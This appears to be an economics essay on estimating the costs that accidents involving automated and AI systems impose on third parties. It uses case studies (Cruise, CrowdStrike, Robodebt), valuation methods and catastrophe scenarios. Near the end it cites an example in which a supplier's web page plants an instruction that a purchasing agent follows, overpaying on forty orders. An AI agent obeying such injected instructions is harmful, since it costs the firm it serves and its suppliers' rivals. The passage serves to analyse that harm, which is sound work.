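Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. According to prosecutors, on 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car (Local News Matters, 2024). The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

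The Cruise car therefore caused only some of the woman's injuries. A human driver, who was never Cruise's agent, hit her first. It is hard to say whether any driver could have avoided running over her next, but a human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car. The dragging is most clearly due to automation, but no published figure separates the injuries it caused from the earlier ones.

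The press reported in 2024 that Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. The payment is a transfer and an imperfect measure of her loss, since a company in Cruise's position would also pay to avoid a public trial.

The fines were small by comparison, and both were for misreporting the accident to regulators. The U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced a $500,000 criminal fine against Cruise for submitting a false report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as part of a deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for reports that omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. An honest report of the same collision would have avoided both fines, so they are costs of the accident only in that it gave Cruise something to conceal.

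The collision may have cost much more, depending on how much of what happened next is attributed to it. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the collision, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

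The accident cost General Motors the difference between what the service would have been worth without the collision and what it was worth afterwards. The $10 billion doesn't measure this loss, because the company had spent most of that money before the collision. If a surviving service would have been worth $3 billion, and there was a 60% chance that General Motors would have closed it anyway, the collision cost the company 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion on average. If that chance was 90%, the cost falls to $300 million. If the service would only have gone on losing money, closing it early saved money. The accident's share in the closure is the most uncertain number in the case, and it could change the principal's loss by more than all the fines and payments combined.

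General Motors' losses have little effect on the gap between its costs and society's, because a billion dollars it loses changes the gap only by what others gain or lose as a result. Competing robotaxi companies probably gained passengers and engineers. Cruise's staff lost jobs, and some riders lost a service they liked. The suspension may also have spared other people from collisions.

If the settlement exactly compensated the woman for the harm the robotaxi did to her, the gap would be about −$2 million, the amount of the fines, before counting effects on riders, staff and rivals. If that harm far exceeded $12 million, the gap would be positive. Either way, it is probably small compared with what General Motors lost from the suspension.

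### CrowdStrike, 2024

Companies install CrowdStrike's security software on their computers and let CrowdStrike update it remotely. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed many of those computers at once. Gorelick (2024) describes an outage that lasted for days, grounded aircraft and closed businesses. The customers had delegated their security to CrowdStrike, so they could also count as principals. But CrowdStrike decided when and how to release the update. If we treat it as the principal, its customers' losses are part of the gap between what the accident cost the principal and what it cost society.

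The best-known estimate of those losses comes from Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published five days after the outage, puts the direct financial loss at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks this down by sector: $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for finance and $0.86 billion for air travel.

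Parametrix also gives an average loss of $44 million per company, but $5.4 billion spread over 500 companies is only about $11 million each. The higher average must give most weight to the companies the outage hit hardest. Average losses range from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for an airline, so multiplying any one average by the number of customers would give a very misleading total.

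The $5.4 billion leaves out losses to smaller companies, most foreign companies, public bodies and passengers who slept in airports, among others. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) itself notes that critical services suffered beyond the direct financial losses. But the Society of Actuaries explains that "direct losses" here means lost revenue and increased expenses. Lost revenue overstates the loss to society, because a shop that couldn't take payments on Friday may have made the same sales on Saturday, or a competitor may have made them.

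Delta Air Lines told investors that the outage had reduced its revenue by $380 million, mainly through refunds and compensation to passengers, and added $170 million of expenses, while the cancelled flights saved it $50 million of fuel, for a net loss of about $500 million. That figure includes losses that refunds shifted from passengers to Delta. If an airline refunds a $300 fare for a cancelled trip that was worth $400 to the passenger, the airline loses $300 and the passenger is still $100 worse off. Together they lose $400, the value of the trip. Adding the airline's $300 to the full $400 would count $300 of the loss twice.

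Delta's figure also provides a check on Parametrix's estimate, because it is nearly 60% of what Parametrix attributed to all air travel. Both numbers may be right, since Delta took longer to recover than other airlines. But Delta was preparing a lawsuit, which gave it a reason to claim a high figure, and Parametrix had only a few days of data.

Insurance covered a small part of these losses. Parametrix expected cyber policies to pay no more than 10% to 20%, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits. CIO Dive reports a preliminary estimate by the risk modeller CyberCube of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the whole cyber insurance market. The two ranges cover different groups of policyholders, so their overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems. Whichever is right, the gap between the cost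 to the principal and the cost to society is the same, because neither insurers nor their customers are the principal, and a paid claim only moves the loss between them.

The amount CrowdStrike itself had to pay does matter, and its contracts kept that low. Its lawyers told Delta that the contract between the two companies limited damages to single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of Delta's loss. Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge let it proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which might allow Delta to recover more than the limit. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed passengers' case against CrowdStrike because federal airline law barred it. The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so they never had a chance to refuse its terms.

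CrowdStrike recorded tens of millions of dollars of costs from the incident in each of the next few quarters. It also offered customers extra products and flexible terms to keep their business, which were transfers to the extent that customers valued them. Its total loss is not fully known because it includes lost sales. But the gap between society's loss and CrowdStrike's depends on the uncompensated losses of its customers and of the people who relied on them. If half of the $5.4 billion merely moved to competitors or to a later date, and CrowdStrike gave its customers compensation worth $500 million, the gap would still be $2.2 billion, before counting anyone outside the largest US companies. Society therefore clearly lost more than CrowdStrike did, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and the least reliable estimate is the share of lost revenue that other businesses picked up.

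### Robodebt, 2015–2019

In the Australian case, known as Robodebt, the principal was a government. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had been overpaid social security benefits. From about July 2015, its system took each person's income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged income was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed excess.

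Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The system averages the income over all 26 fortnights, so it wrongly calculates that the student earned A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government took some of this money directly from tax refunds and bank accounts.

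Robodebt only partly fits the definition of an accident. The government's own lawyers had expressed doubts about averaging in 2014, and tribunals repeatedly rejected it. Beach thought the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, yet the scheme ran until November 2019. Officials may not have foreseen the first wrongful demands, but it is hard to believe they didn't foresee the last ones.

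The principal expected the package of measures that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and by the end it had collected A$751 million that it was not owed. It then had to pay money out to settle lawsuits. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, about A$112 million from the first settlement was distributed in 2022. A second settlement, which the parties signed in September 2025 and the court approved in June 2026, provides up to another A$548.5 million: A$475 million for compensation, A$60 million for administering the payments and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

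The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include a large sum that isn't a cost. The A$1.763 billion of unlawful claims plus the two settlements comes to A$2.424 billion, almost exactly the reported total. But the government never collected about A$1 billion of those claims, and dropping a demand for money that nobody owes costs nothing. (Some recipients really had been overpaid, so the government did lose the chance to recover part of that sum.) The A$751 million it did collect shouldn't count either once the government has paid it back, because it then has what it started with. That leaves the two settlements, about A$660 million, plus the unreported cost of running the scheme, undoing it and holding a Royal Commission into it.

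| Stage | Government's loss (A$ million) | Loss of the people it pursued (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| After collecting the money | −751 | 751 + other harm |
| After repaying it | 0 | Other harm |
| After both settlements | about 660 | Other harm − about 552 |

The last row differs between the two columns because some of the settlement money never reaches the people whom the government pursued. Some covers administration and legal costs, and A$35 million of the compensation goes to the company that financed the litigation. Most of this money pays for work or for taking a risk, so it isn't a gain that offsets the harm.

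The figure for "other harm" is the weakest, and it covers what most people would consider the scheme's worst effects. The New Daily reports that some people went without food and that others took their own lives. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt. He calls the suffering immeasurable and says no amount of money could be adequate compensation.

However, the settlement limits what it will pay for. Claimants who repaid money can take A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm. Those who want more must prove their losses, and can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for most other non-financial harm, although one other category of damages has no limit. If someone died, their estate can recover funeral expenses. People close to them can also claim for the first time, but only if the death made them mentally ill, and none of these sums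 is an estimate of what the person's life was worth.

In her announcement *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the size of the settlement reflected the harm done to vulnerable Australians. She was blaming her political opponents' policy, and the amount was negotiated in a mediation where each side also had to consider its chances in court. About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, fewer than a third of those the government had pursued. Beach expected the fund to cover individual claims at close to their full assessed value, but that assessment excludes people who never registered.

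A break-even calculation can show whether the gap is likely to be positive without putting a price on the harm. The two settlements, which include the largest class action settlement in Australian history, pay the 433,000 affected people about A$552 million, or roughly A$1,275 each. The gap is positive if the scheme did more harm than that to the average person, not counting the money it took and gave back. A$1,275 may be more than enough for someone who spent an afternoon on the phone and then proved the department wrong, but it is far too little for people who lost their health, their home or a relative. Because a small number of deaths would raise the average considerably, the gap is very likely positive.

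### What decides the sign

| Accident | Principal's loss | Everyone else's net loss (the gap) | Weakest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | About $521 million, plus lost business | Negative, at most about $470 million below zero before rivals' gains | Harm from a week of costlier trading |
| Cruise | $10–14 million in fines and reported settlement, plus the suspension | Sign uncertain, probably small | The accident's share in the closure |
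| CrowdStrike | Not known in full | Positive, probably billions of dollars | Lost revenue that other businesses gained |
| Robodebt | About A$660 million, plus administration | Very likely positive, size unknown | Illness, distress and deaths |

Knight's gap is negative because the market's rules let the other traders keep their gains. If the exchanges had cancelled every mistaken trade, those traders would have returned about $460 million, Knight would have needed no rescue, and the same software failure would have produced a gap close to zero. When an AI agent overpays or sends money to the wrong account, the sign of the gap can also depend on whether the recipient has to return the money.

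A supplier's direct costs from an accident can stay almost constant while the losses of others grow with each additional customer. CrowdStrike had to write only one corrected update, whether ten customers or ten thousand had installed the faulty one. But each customer had its own computers to restart and passengers or patients who had to wait.

Contracts determine how much of those losses the supplier pays. If CrowdStrike's contracts had made it pay for everything its customers lost, the gap would have shrunk to the losses of people who had no contract with it, such as the passengers. In a larger accident, the company's ability to pay would also have limited how much it covered.

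Public reaction is harder to classify, because it can cost the principal a great deal without helping anyone else. Cruise's suspension is an example, apart from any gains to rivals and any collisions it prevented. In the Robodebt case, however, the reaction moved money to the victims. The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had when they agreed to the first settlement. Those documents supported the new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Without the second settlement, the government would have paid the people it pursued an average of about A$260 each for all harm other than the money it had taken.

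## How are the costs to third parties estimated?

Robodebt's settlements and Cruise's fines are on record because a government and a company had to pay them. There is no payment record for the distress of people pursued under Robodebt, or for the hours that stranded passengers lost during the CrowdStrike outage, so including those losses in the total means estimating them. Economists developed the techniques for other purposes, such as safety regulation, insurance and national accounts. US road-safety officials have combined several of them in one account that also shows who pays.

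### The road-crash account

*The economic and societal impact of motor vehicle crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates what a year of crashes cost the United States. It is the latest full account from the road-safety regulator NHTSA. Crashes in 2019 killed an estimated 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles, at an economic cost of $340 billion (NHTSA, *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*). Congestion accounts for $36 billion of that, mostly from travel delays and wasted fuel. Claims Journal's *Agency Study* (2023) reports that the total rises to $1.37 trillion once it includes lost quality of life. Pain, disability and lost years of life, for which nobody is billed, therefore make up about three-quarters of the full cost.

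NHTSA's estimate of what crashes cost includes crashes that nobody reported to the police. The agency estimated the number of unreported crashes partly from consumer surveys and observation inside cars, according to *NHTSA*, the Colorado Department of Transportation's reprint of the agency's announcement. Collections of AI incidents have no comparable correction, so totals based on them omit incidents that companies and victims did not disclose.

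NHTSA estimates the total cost of crashes separately from who pays it. It divides a fixed total of $340 billion among payers, so insurance payments are not counted as an extra loss. Taxpayers directly bear $30 billion. According to the driver-safety company eDriving, people not directly involved in a crash pay about three-quarters of the total, or about $255 billion, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and congestion.

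Outsiders pay a much smaller share of the full $1.37 trillion, about 19% ($255 billion) if the injured and their families bear the whole loss of quality of life. This share still doesn't measure external cost, because some people directly involved in a crash did not choose the risk. If a speeding driver is the principal and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's injuries are part of the gap between the principal's costs and society's. An account of an AI accident on NHTSA's model would have to separate the costs to whoever decided to run the system from the costs to everyone else.

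### Repairs and lost output

Repair and response costs are the easiest to estimate. The analyst lists the tasks that the accident caused, multiplies the hours by what the workers' time is worth, and adds the cost of materials and outside experts. The data come from timesheets, invoices and insurance claims. Suppose an AI agent corrupts a clinic's appointment records. Two employees spend 50 hours each restoring them, at $60 an hour, and a consultant charges $4,000, so the response costs $10,000.

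This method misses damage that nobody can repair. If the clinic had no backup and gave up after a day, its repair bill would be smaller and its loss larger. A repair bill can also overstate the loss. When a victim replaces old servers with better ones, part of the money buys an improvement.

When there are no invoices to show what an accident cost, surveys of many victims can provide an estimate. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, cite a 2024 IBM survey of 604 organisations, in which the average data breach cost $4.88 million. Breaches contained within 200 days cost $3.93 million on average, and longer ones $5.46 million. Darapaneni and colleagues treat such differences as associations, not as cause and effect, and a breach may well take longer to contain because it is worse. The average also covers only the organisations' costs,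 not those of the people whose data leaked.

Estimating lost output takes more work. The analyst uses earlier weeks or similar, unaffected firms to estimate what the firm would have produced without the accident, then subtracts what it did produce. The analyst values the missing output, minus the materials and energy the firm saved, and deducts the value of any output the firm makes up later, net of the extra cost of catching up. Suppose a parcel depot adds $100,000 of value on a normal day, and an AI fault closes it on Monday. By Friday it has delivered 70% of the delayed parcels, with $8,000 of extra labour, and customers have cancelled the rest. The depot's lost output is 100,000 − 70,000 + 8,000 = $38,000, excluding what the delay cost the people waiting.

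The least reliable input is usually the share of lost output that a firm later recovers. A factory with spare capacity may recover nearly everything. A restaurant recovers very little, because customers who miss a meal there rarely buy an extra one later. Anyone estimating costs the day after an accident can only guess at recovery, and a firm preparing a lawsuit has a reason to leave it out. Both problems push estimates upwards, as does ignoring sales that competitors gained.

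### Tracing the loss through suppliers and customers

The depot's closure also affects firms that sell to it or buy from it. National statistical offices publish tables of how much each industry buys from every other industry, and economists use them in input–output models to trace an interruption through the economy. Let A be the table of purchases per dollar of output, x the output of each industry, and f what final customers buy. Output has to cover both what industries use and what final customers buy, so

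x = Ax + f, which means x = (I − A)⁻¹f,

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number one.

In a hypothetical economy with two industries and no imports, transport firms buy 20 cents of parts for each dollar of their output, and parts makers buy 10 cents of transport for each dollar of theirs. If an AI failure leads final customers to buy $10 million less transport, transport firms buy $2 million less in parts, parts makers then buy $0.2 million less transport, and the effect continues in ever smaller rounds. In total, transport output falls by $10.2 million and parts output by $2.0 million.

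The sum of $12.2 million counts the parts twice, the same error as adding the farm's lost sale to the café's. If the analyst counts only the value that each industry adds, the loss is $8.2 million in transport and $1.8 million in parts, or the original $10 million. In this example, the model doesn't change the total, but it shows that parts makers, who had no dealings with the AI system, bear 18% of the loss.

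The equation traces effects from customers back to suppliers, but an AI outage often does damage in the other direction, by depriving customers of something they need. The tables are a poor guide to that damage because they record how much hospitals spend on software, not whether a hospital can operate without it. Losing a service that makes up 1% of a firm's costs might stop all of its work, or none of it if the staff can use paper for a day. The basic model also assumes that firms can't switch supplier, use up stocks or catch up later, so it tends to overstate the cost of a long interruption.

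### The price of a small risk of death

Economists value deaths by measuring what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The $14.2 million is called the value of a statistical life. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the pay of workers in dangerous and safer jobs, after allowing for differences in skill and location. Economists treat the extra pay as the price of the extra risk.

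The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its latest update, effective 20 March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The department adjusts the value for prices and real incomes, and it has risen 56% from $9.1 million in 2012. A comparison between an old accident and a recent one therefore needs the same base year for both, or the recent one will look worse even if it killed no more people.

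Counting only the economic cost of a death gives a much lower number. KOZE's *NHTSA*, a local news report on the crash study, puts it at $1.6 million per death in 2019, over 90% of which is legal costs and lost work, whether at a job or at home. The Department of Transportation's value for that year was $10.9 million, nearly seven times as much. Adding the two would count some lost earnings twice, because people already consider their future income when deciding how much they would pay to stay alive.

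Analysts need to price injuries too, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets rules for valuing them on a comparable basis. Suppose a medical AI system injures 200 people, and an analyst counts each injury as a tenth of a death. The injuries then cost as much as 20 deaths, or $284 million at $14.2 million per death, all of which would be missing from an estimate that counted only deaths.

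The evidence from wages has weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others do, which would make the value too low for the general public. Workers also accepted the risk for pay, while a patient whose hospital depends on a faulty AI system did not agree to the risk. The value also holds only for small risks, since someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept certain death for $14.2 million.

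### What happens when an agency leaves the price out

Two US agencies changed how they use these values in early 2026. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its April 2024 guidance, which valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's. Its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (Federal Register, 2026) says the guidance conflicted with other federal guidance and used a flawed method. The notice quotes a 2023 comment in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. If an accident killed two adults and a child, the 2024 guidance would have raised the estimated cost of the deaths by a third.

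In a January rule on turbines that burn fossil fuels, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life* reports that the agency had used a value of around $11.7 million per statistical life for about thirty years. The EPA will still estimate how much pollution a rule prevents. The agency argued that its earlier single figures led the public to think it understood the health effects better than it did.

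Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had for decades published ranges and alternative calculations alongside its single figures. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the software for this, so he is partly defending his own work. But he and Krupnick also object that the cost of complying with a rule is uncertain. The EPA's analysis of the turbine rule discusses that uncertainty in six lines and still reports the cost in dollars. The omitted benefits can be very large. The EPA had estimated that its 2024 standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

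The legal effect is smaller than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health, and that presidential orders require the cost-benefit analyses.

Critics accused the EPA of valuing a life at zero, and the agency answered that leaving out a dollar figure did not mean ignoring the harm. But leaving an amount out of a sum has the same effect as entering zero. Anyone who added up the published costs of the Hugging Face intrusion and called the total its social cost would be counting any unpublished costs as zero.

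### Harms that nobody buys or sells

Economists use surveys to value harms such as lost privacy and weeks of worry, which people don't buy and sell and which therefore can't be valued from bills or wages. In a stated-choice survey, respondents choose between options that differ in price and risk. Suppose one messaging service costs $10 a month and has a 2% chance each year of leaking a user's messages, while another costs $12 and has a 1% chance. Someone who finds the two equally attractive would pay $24 a year to cut the annual risk by one percentage point, which values a leak at $2,400. The analyst repeats the question with other prices and risks and averages the results over a representative sample.

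The answers may not apply in other countries. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a survey of this kind on privacy in India, with respondents from different states, incomes, languages and genders. In their own analysis, they had to assume that the results of American experiments hold in India.

Survey respondents also tend to overstate what they would pay, because the money is imaginary. The wording of the question matters too, because people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A user might pay $20 to keep a photograph private but want $80 to let a stranger have it. Asking what payment people would accept is arguably right for third parties, since they did not consent to the harm, and in this example it gives a figure four times as high. Answers can also barely change with the size of the harm, so that people offer about the same to protect 2,000 medical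 records as to protect 200,000. A total calculated from the value per record could then vary about a hundredfold, depending on which number the survey used.

### Share prices

For a listed company, the change in share price provides an estimate within hours. Economists calculate how much the price would have moved with the rest of the market that day, and attribute the remaining change to the accident. If shares in a $200 billion company fall by 5% on the news, and a general fall in the market explains one percentage point of that, its owners have lost about 4%, or $8 billion.

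Such a study measures only what owners lose. Darapaneni and colleagues recall that Facebook's market value fell by roughly $100 billion in the two weeks after the March 2018 disclosures about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained users' data. None of that was a loss to the users, and the figure is not adjusted for movements in the wider market.

An analyst can apply the method to third parties by studying the share prices of clients, suppliers and competitors, counting competitors' gains as negative losses. This works only when the losses are large relative to the company's value. If a client worth $1 billion loses $600,000, its shares should fall by 0.06%, but shares often move by more than 1% in a day for no obvious reason. The method can't measure losses to employees, patients and family businesses, because they have no share price.

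### How often, and how badly

All these techniques price an accident that has already happened. To estimate the cost of accidents in an average year, an analyst needs their frequency and severity, and can combine the two by simulation. A computer randomly draws a number of accidents for one imaginary year, draws a cost for each, and adds up the costs. The average over many thousands of such years gives the expected annual cost, and the worst years show how high the annual cost could be. The inputs come from insurance claims, incident records and, where those are insufficient, expert judgement.

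Whether accidents happen together can matter more than how often they happen. Suppose 400 firms use AI agents, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs it $600,000. The expected cost is 400 × 0.01 × $600,000 = $2.4 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the total exceeds $6 million in fewer than one year in 300. If all the firms run the same model and fail together, the total is $240 million in one year out of 100, on average, and zero in the rest.

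Severity is even harder to estimate when a few accidents cause most of the damage. Suppose every accident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than x million is 1/xᵏ. The average cost is then k/(k − 1) million, which is $3 million if k is 1.5 and $11 million if k is 1.1. Twenty recorded accidents are too few to tell these two cases apart reliably. Their average will also usually be below the true average, because the rare accident that would have raised it has probably not happened yet.

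Incident databases mostly record events without their costs, so they are not enough to estimate costs to third parties. In a study described by Homeland Security News Wire, Eling recommends that insurers price AI cover using scenarios. An insurer would describe a particular failure, such as a day without a widely used model, and estimate its cost. That estimate may be fairly reliable even if the probability of the failure is little more than a guess, but for an accident with no precedent, both the cost and the probability are uncertain.

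### An invented outage

In a hypothetical accident, a fault in a developer's AI agent disables 400 client firms for a day. The developer loses $50 million through repairs and lost business that nobody else gains. The clients would normally add $600 million of value that day. They recover 60% of it over the next few weeks and competitors gain nothing, so the clients' net loss is $240 million. Their customers lose $120 million through delays and spoiled plans. Twenty of the clients are hospitals, where the outage raises each of 30,000 patients' risk of death by 1 in 10,000. That makes three expected deaths, which add $39 million if each death is valued at $13 million.

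The developer pays its clients $30 million in compensation, which is a transfer.

| Loss ($ million) | Total | Developer bears | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's repairs and lost business | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Clients' lost output after catch-up | 240 | 30 | 210 |
| Losses of the clients' customers | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Three expected deaths | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| All | 449 | 80 | 369 |

The total social cost is $449 million, the principal's loss is $80 million and the gap is $369 million.

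The value of a statistical life has little effect on this result. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, the three deaths cost $42.6 million, and at the EPA's former $11.7 million, they cost $35.1 million, so the total changes by less than 1% either way. The number of deaths matters more. Ten deaths instead of three would add $91 million.

The two weakest inputs are how much output the clients recover and how much the customers lose. The clients lose $120 million if they recover 80% of their output instead of 60%, and $360 million if they recover 40%. The estimate of the customers' losses is based on surveys and guesses about how people spent the day, and the losses could plausibly be anywhere from $40 million to $240 million. The table gives the gap for each combination.

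| The gap ($ million) | Customers lose 40 | Customers lose 120 | Customers lose 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients recover 80% | 169 | 249 | 369 |
| Clients recover 60% | 289 | 369 | 489 |
| Clients recover 40% | 409 | 489 | 609 |

The gap runs from $169 million to $609 million, and the total social cost from $249 million to $689 million. Clients that recover slowly probably keep their customers waiting longer, so the two inputs are likely to be high together or low together. Treating them as independent would make the range look narrower than it is.

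Averaging the nine results would treat them as equally likely, and nobody knows whether they are. When two major studies implied different numbers of deaths from fine particles, the EPA published both estimates and warned readers not to average them, according to Hubbell and Krupnick. In all nine cases here, the developer bears between 12% and 32% of the total, so most of the loss falls on others whichever values of the two inputs are used.

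### Two shortcuts from 2026

A full account takes time and data that a firm deciding whether to deploy an AI system rarely has. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses a multiplier instead, in a model that is mainly about how much AI a firm should deploy. A security breach happens with probability p and costs the firm L, so the firm's expected loss is pL. A compromised agent may also damage customers, partners and infrastructure. Choi sets the total social damage at

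(1 + e)pL,

where e is what others lose for each dollar that the firm loses. If e is 0 the firm bears everything, and if e is 1 others lose as much as the firm does. The expected external cost is e × pL.

Choi illustrates the model with values of e from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, and presents these numbers as choices that fit the model, not as estimates. In the invented outage, others lose $399 million before compensation and the developer loses $50 million, so e is about 8. A forecaster who used the healthcare value of 1.5 would have predicted a social cost of $125 million instead of $449 million. Compensation raises the developer's loss to $80 million and lowers e to 4.6, although the accident is the same. Anyone who applies a multiplier from one accident to another therefore needs to know whether the firm's loss included what it paid to victims.

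The value of e also varies with the size of the accident. The $800 billion developer from the earlier example bears all of an $80 billion harm, so e is 0. It bears only $800 billion of a $5 trillion harm, so e is 5.25, and the same amount of a $50 trillion harm, so e is 61.5. Choi also assumes that e is never negative, but Knight Capital's trading error would need a value of perhaps −0.9, because other traders gained most of what Knight lost.

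Darapaneni and colleagues break the harm into factors instead. For a system that acts on its own, they write

expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation.

Exposure is the value at risk in the affected system. Action authority is how much the AI system may change without a human, and propagation is the number of further steps the AI system takes before someone catches the failure. The paper's example is a purchasing agent that may order supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review.

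If every order was at the limit, the manufacturer that runs the agent overpaid by about 8,300 rupees each time, or 333,000 rupees in all. Stopping the agent after ten orders would have cut the total to 83,000. The formula is most useful for showing that a firm can reduce harm without making failures rarer. It is less useful for measuring the gap between the principal's cost and society's, because the overpayment is the principal's own loss and a transfer to the supplier, and much of the rival's lost profit went to the same supplier. Darapaneni and colleagues define the external cost as the product summed over every party that the action reaches, and they acknowledge that a complete account would also subtract outsiders' gains.

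The factors are also hard to estimate separately, because different values can produce the same loss. In the invented outage, clients lose $240 million if exposure is $6 million per client, authority is one-tenth and propagation is 400 clients. They lose the same amount if exposure is $12 million per client and authority is one-twentieth. With a 1% chance of failure a year, the expected harm to clients is $2.4 million a year in both cases, but the agent could reach twice as large a share of the exposed value in the first.

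Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula "a conceptual model, not an empirically calibrated law". Elsewhere in the book, they give a related equation comparing the cost of human review with the harm from unreviewed actions, and say its parameters "are not estimated anywhere". They want researchers to start by measuring, in a real deployment, the harm per unreviewed action and how far errors spread. A company could begin with its own agent's logs, which would list all forty orders but not the rival supplier's losses.

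## How can the cost of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Each input to the invented outage resembles something that has happened. Software faults have closed businesses for a day, and workers have accepted higher pay for small risks of death. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI accident that kills most of humanity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. None has happened, so they estimate the probability of one from statistical extrapolation, trends in technology, and near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

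A second difficulty is that a catastrophe could change the prices used to value it. Valuing a warehouse of spoiled goods at its market price assumes that the loss doesn't affect other prices, but losing half the world's output would change what everything is worth. Many of the people harmed may also never be born, so they can't be surveyed about what they would have paid to prevent the accident.

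### Scenarios of systemic cyber loss

Insurers have to plan for events larger than any in their records. One method is to write a detailed story of such an event and run its consequences through a model of the economy. *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2014) applies this method to an imaginary company called Sybil. Its database software has 300,000 business customers and about half the world market.

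In their scenario, a malicious employee hides code in a routine update. For fifteen months, the code puts small errors into customers' data and corrupts the backups. When the errors are discovered, businesses and consumers stop trusting computers. The team estimated the output lost over five years by feeding lower productivity, confidence and consumption into a model of the world economy. The loss is $4.5 trillion, or 8% of one year's world output, in the standard version and $15 trillion in the most extreme. The scenario involves sabotage, but an AI coding agent could introduce similar errors by accident.

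The loss depends heavily on how long the errors go unnoticed. Two of the four versions have the same "impact factor", but the errors stay hidden for 15 months in one and 24 months in the other. The loss is $8.8 trillion in the first and $15 trillion in the second.

The probability estimate has much weaker support than the modelling. Ruffle and colleagues asked experts to help them choose an event with about a 1-in-100 chance each year, and say that this figure is "not rigorously determined". They also emphasise that the scenario is a stress test, not a prediction.

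The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) worked with the same Cambridge centre on a scenario in which a cyber attack disrupts a major payments system. The loss over five years ranges from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a probability of 3.32%, the middle one 0.50% and the worst 0.12%. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion.

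It is unclear whether the $140 billion expected loss covers one year or five. Lloyd's says the probabilities are for the next five years, but it also describes the 3.32% event as "1 in 30-year", which implies a chance of about 3.3% in a single year. Its *Research methodology* also calls the expected loss an "average annual loss". The attack's average annual cost is $140 billion if the figure covers one year and $28 billion if it covers five.

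The expected loss is also sensitive to the probability of the worst version, which is the hardest to check. That version contributes only about $19 billion of the $140 billion, but if its probability were 1% instead of 0.12%, the expected loss would double.

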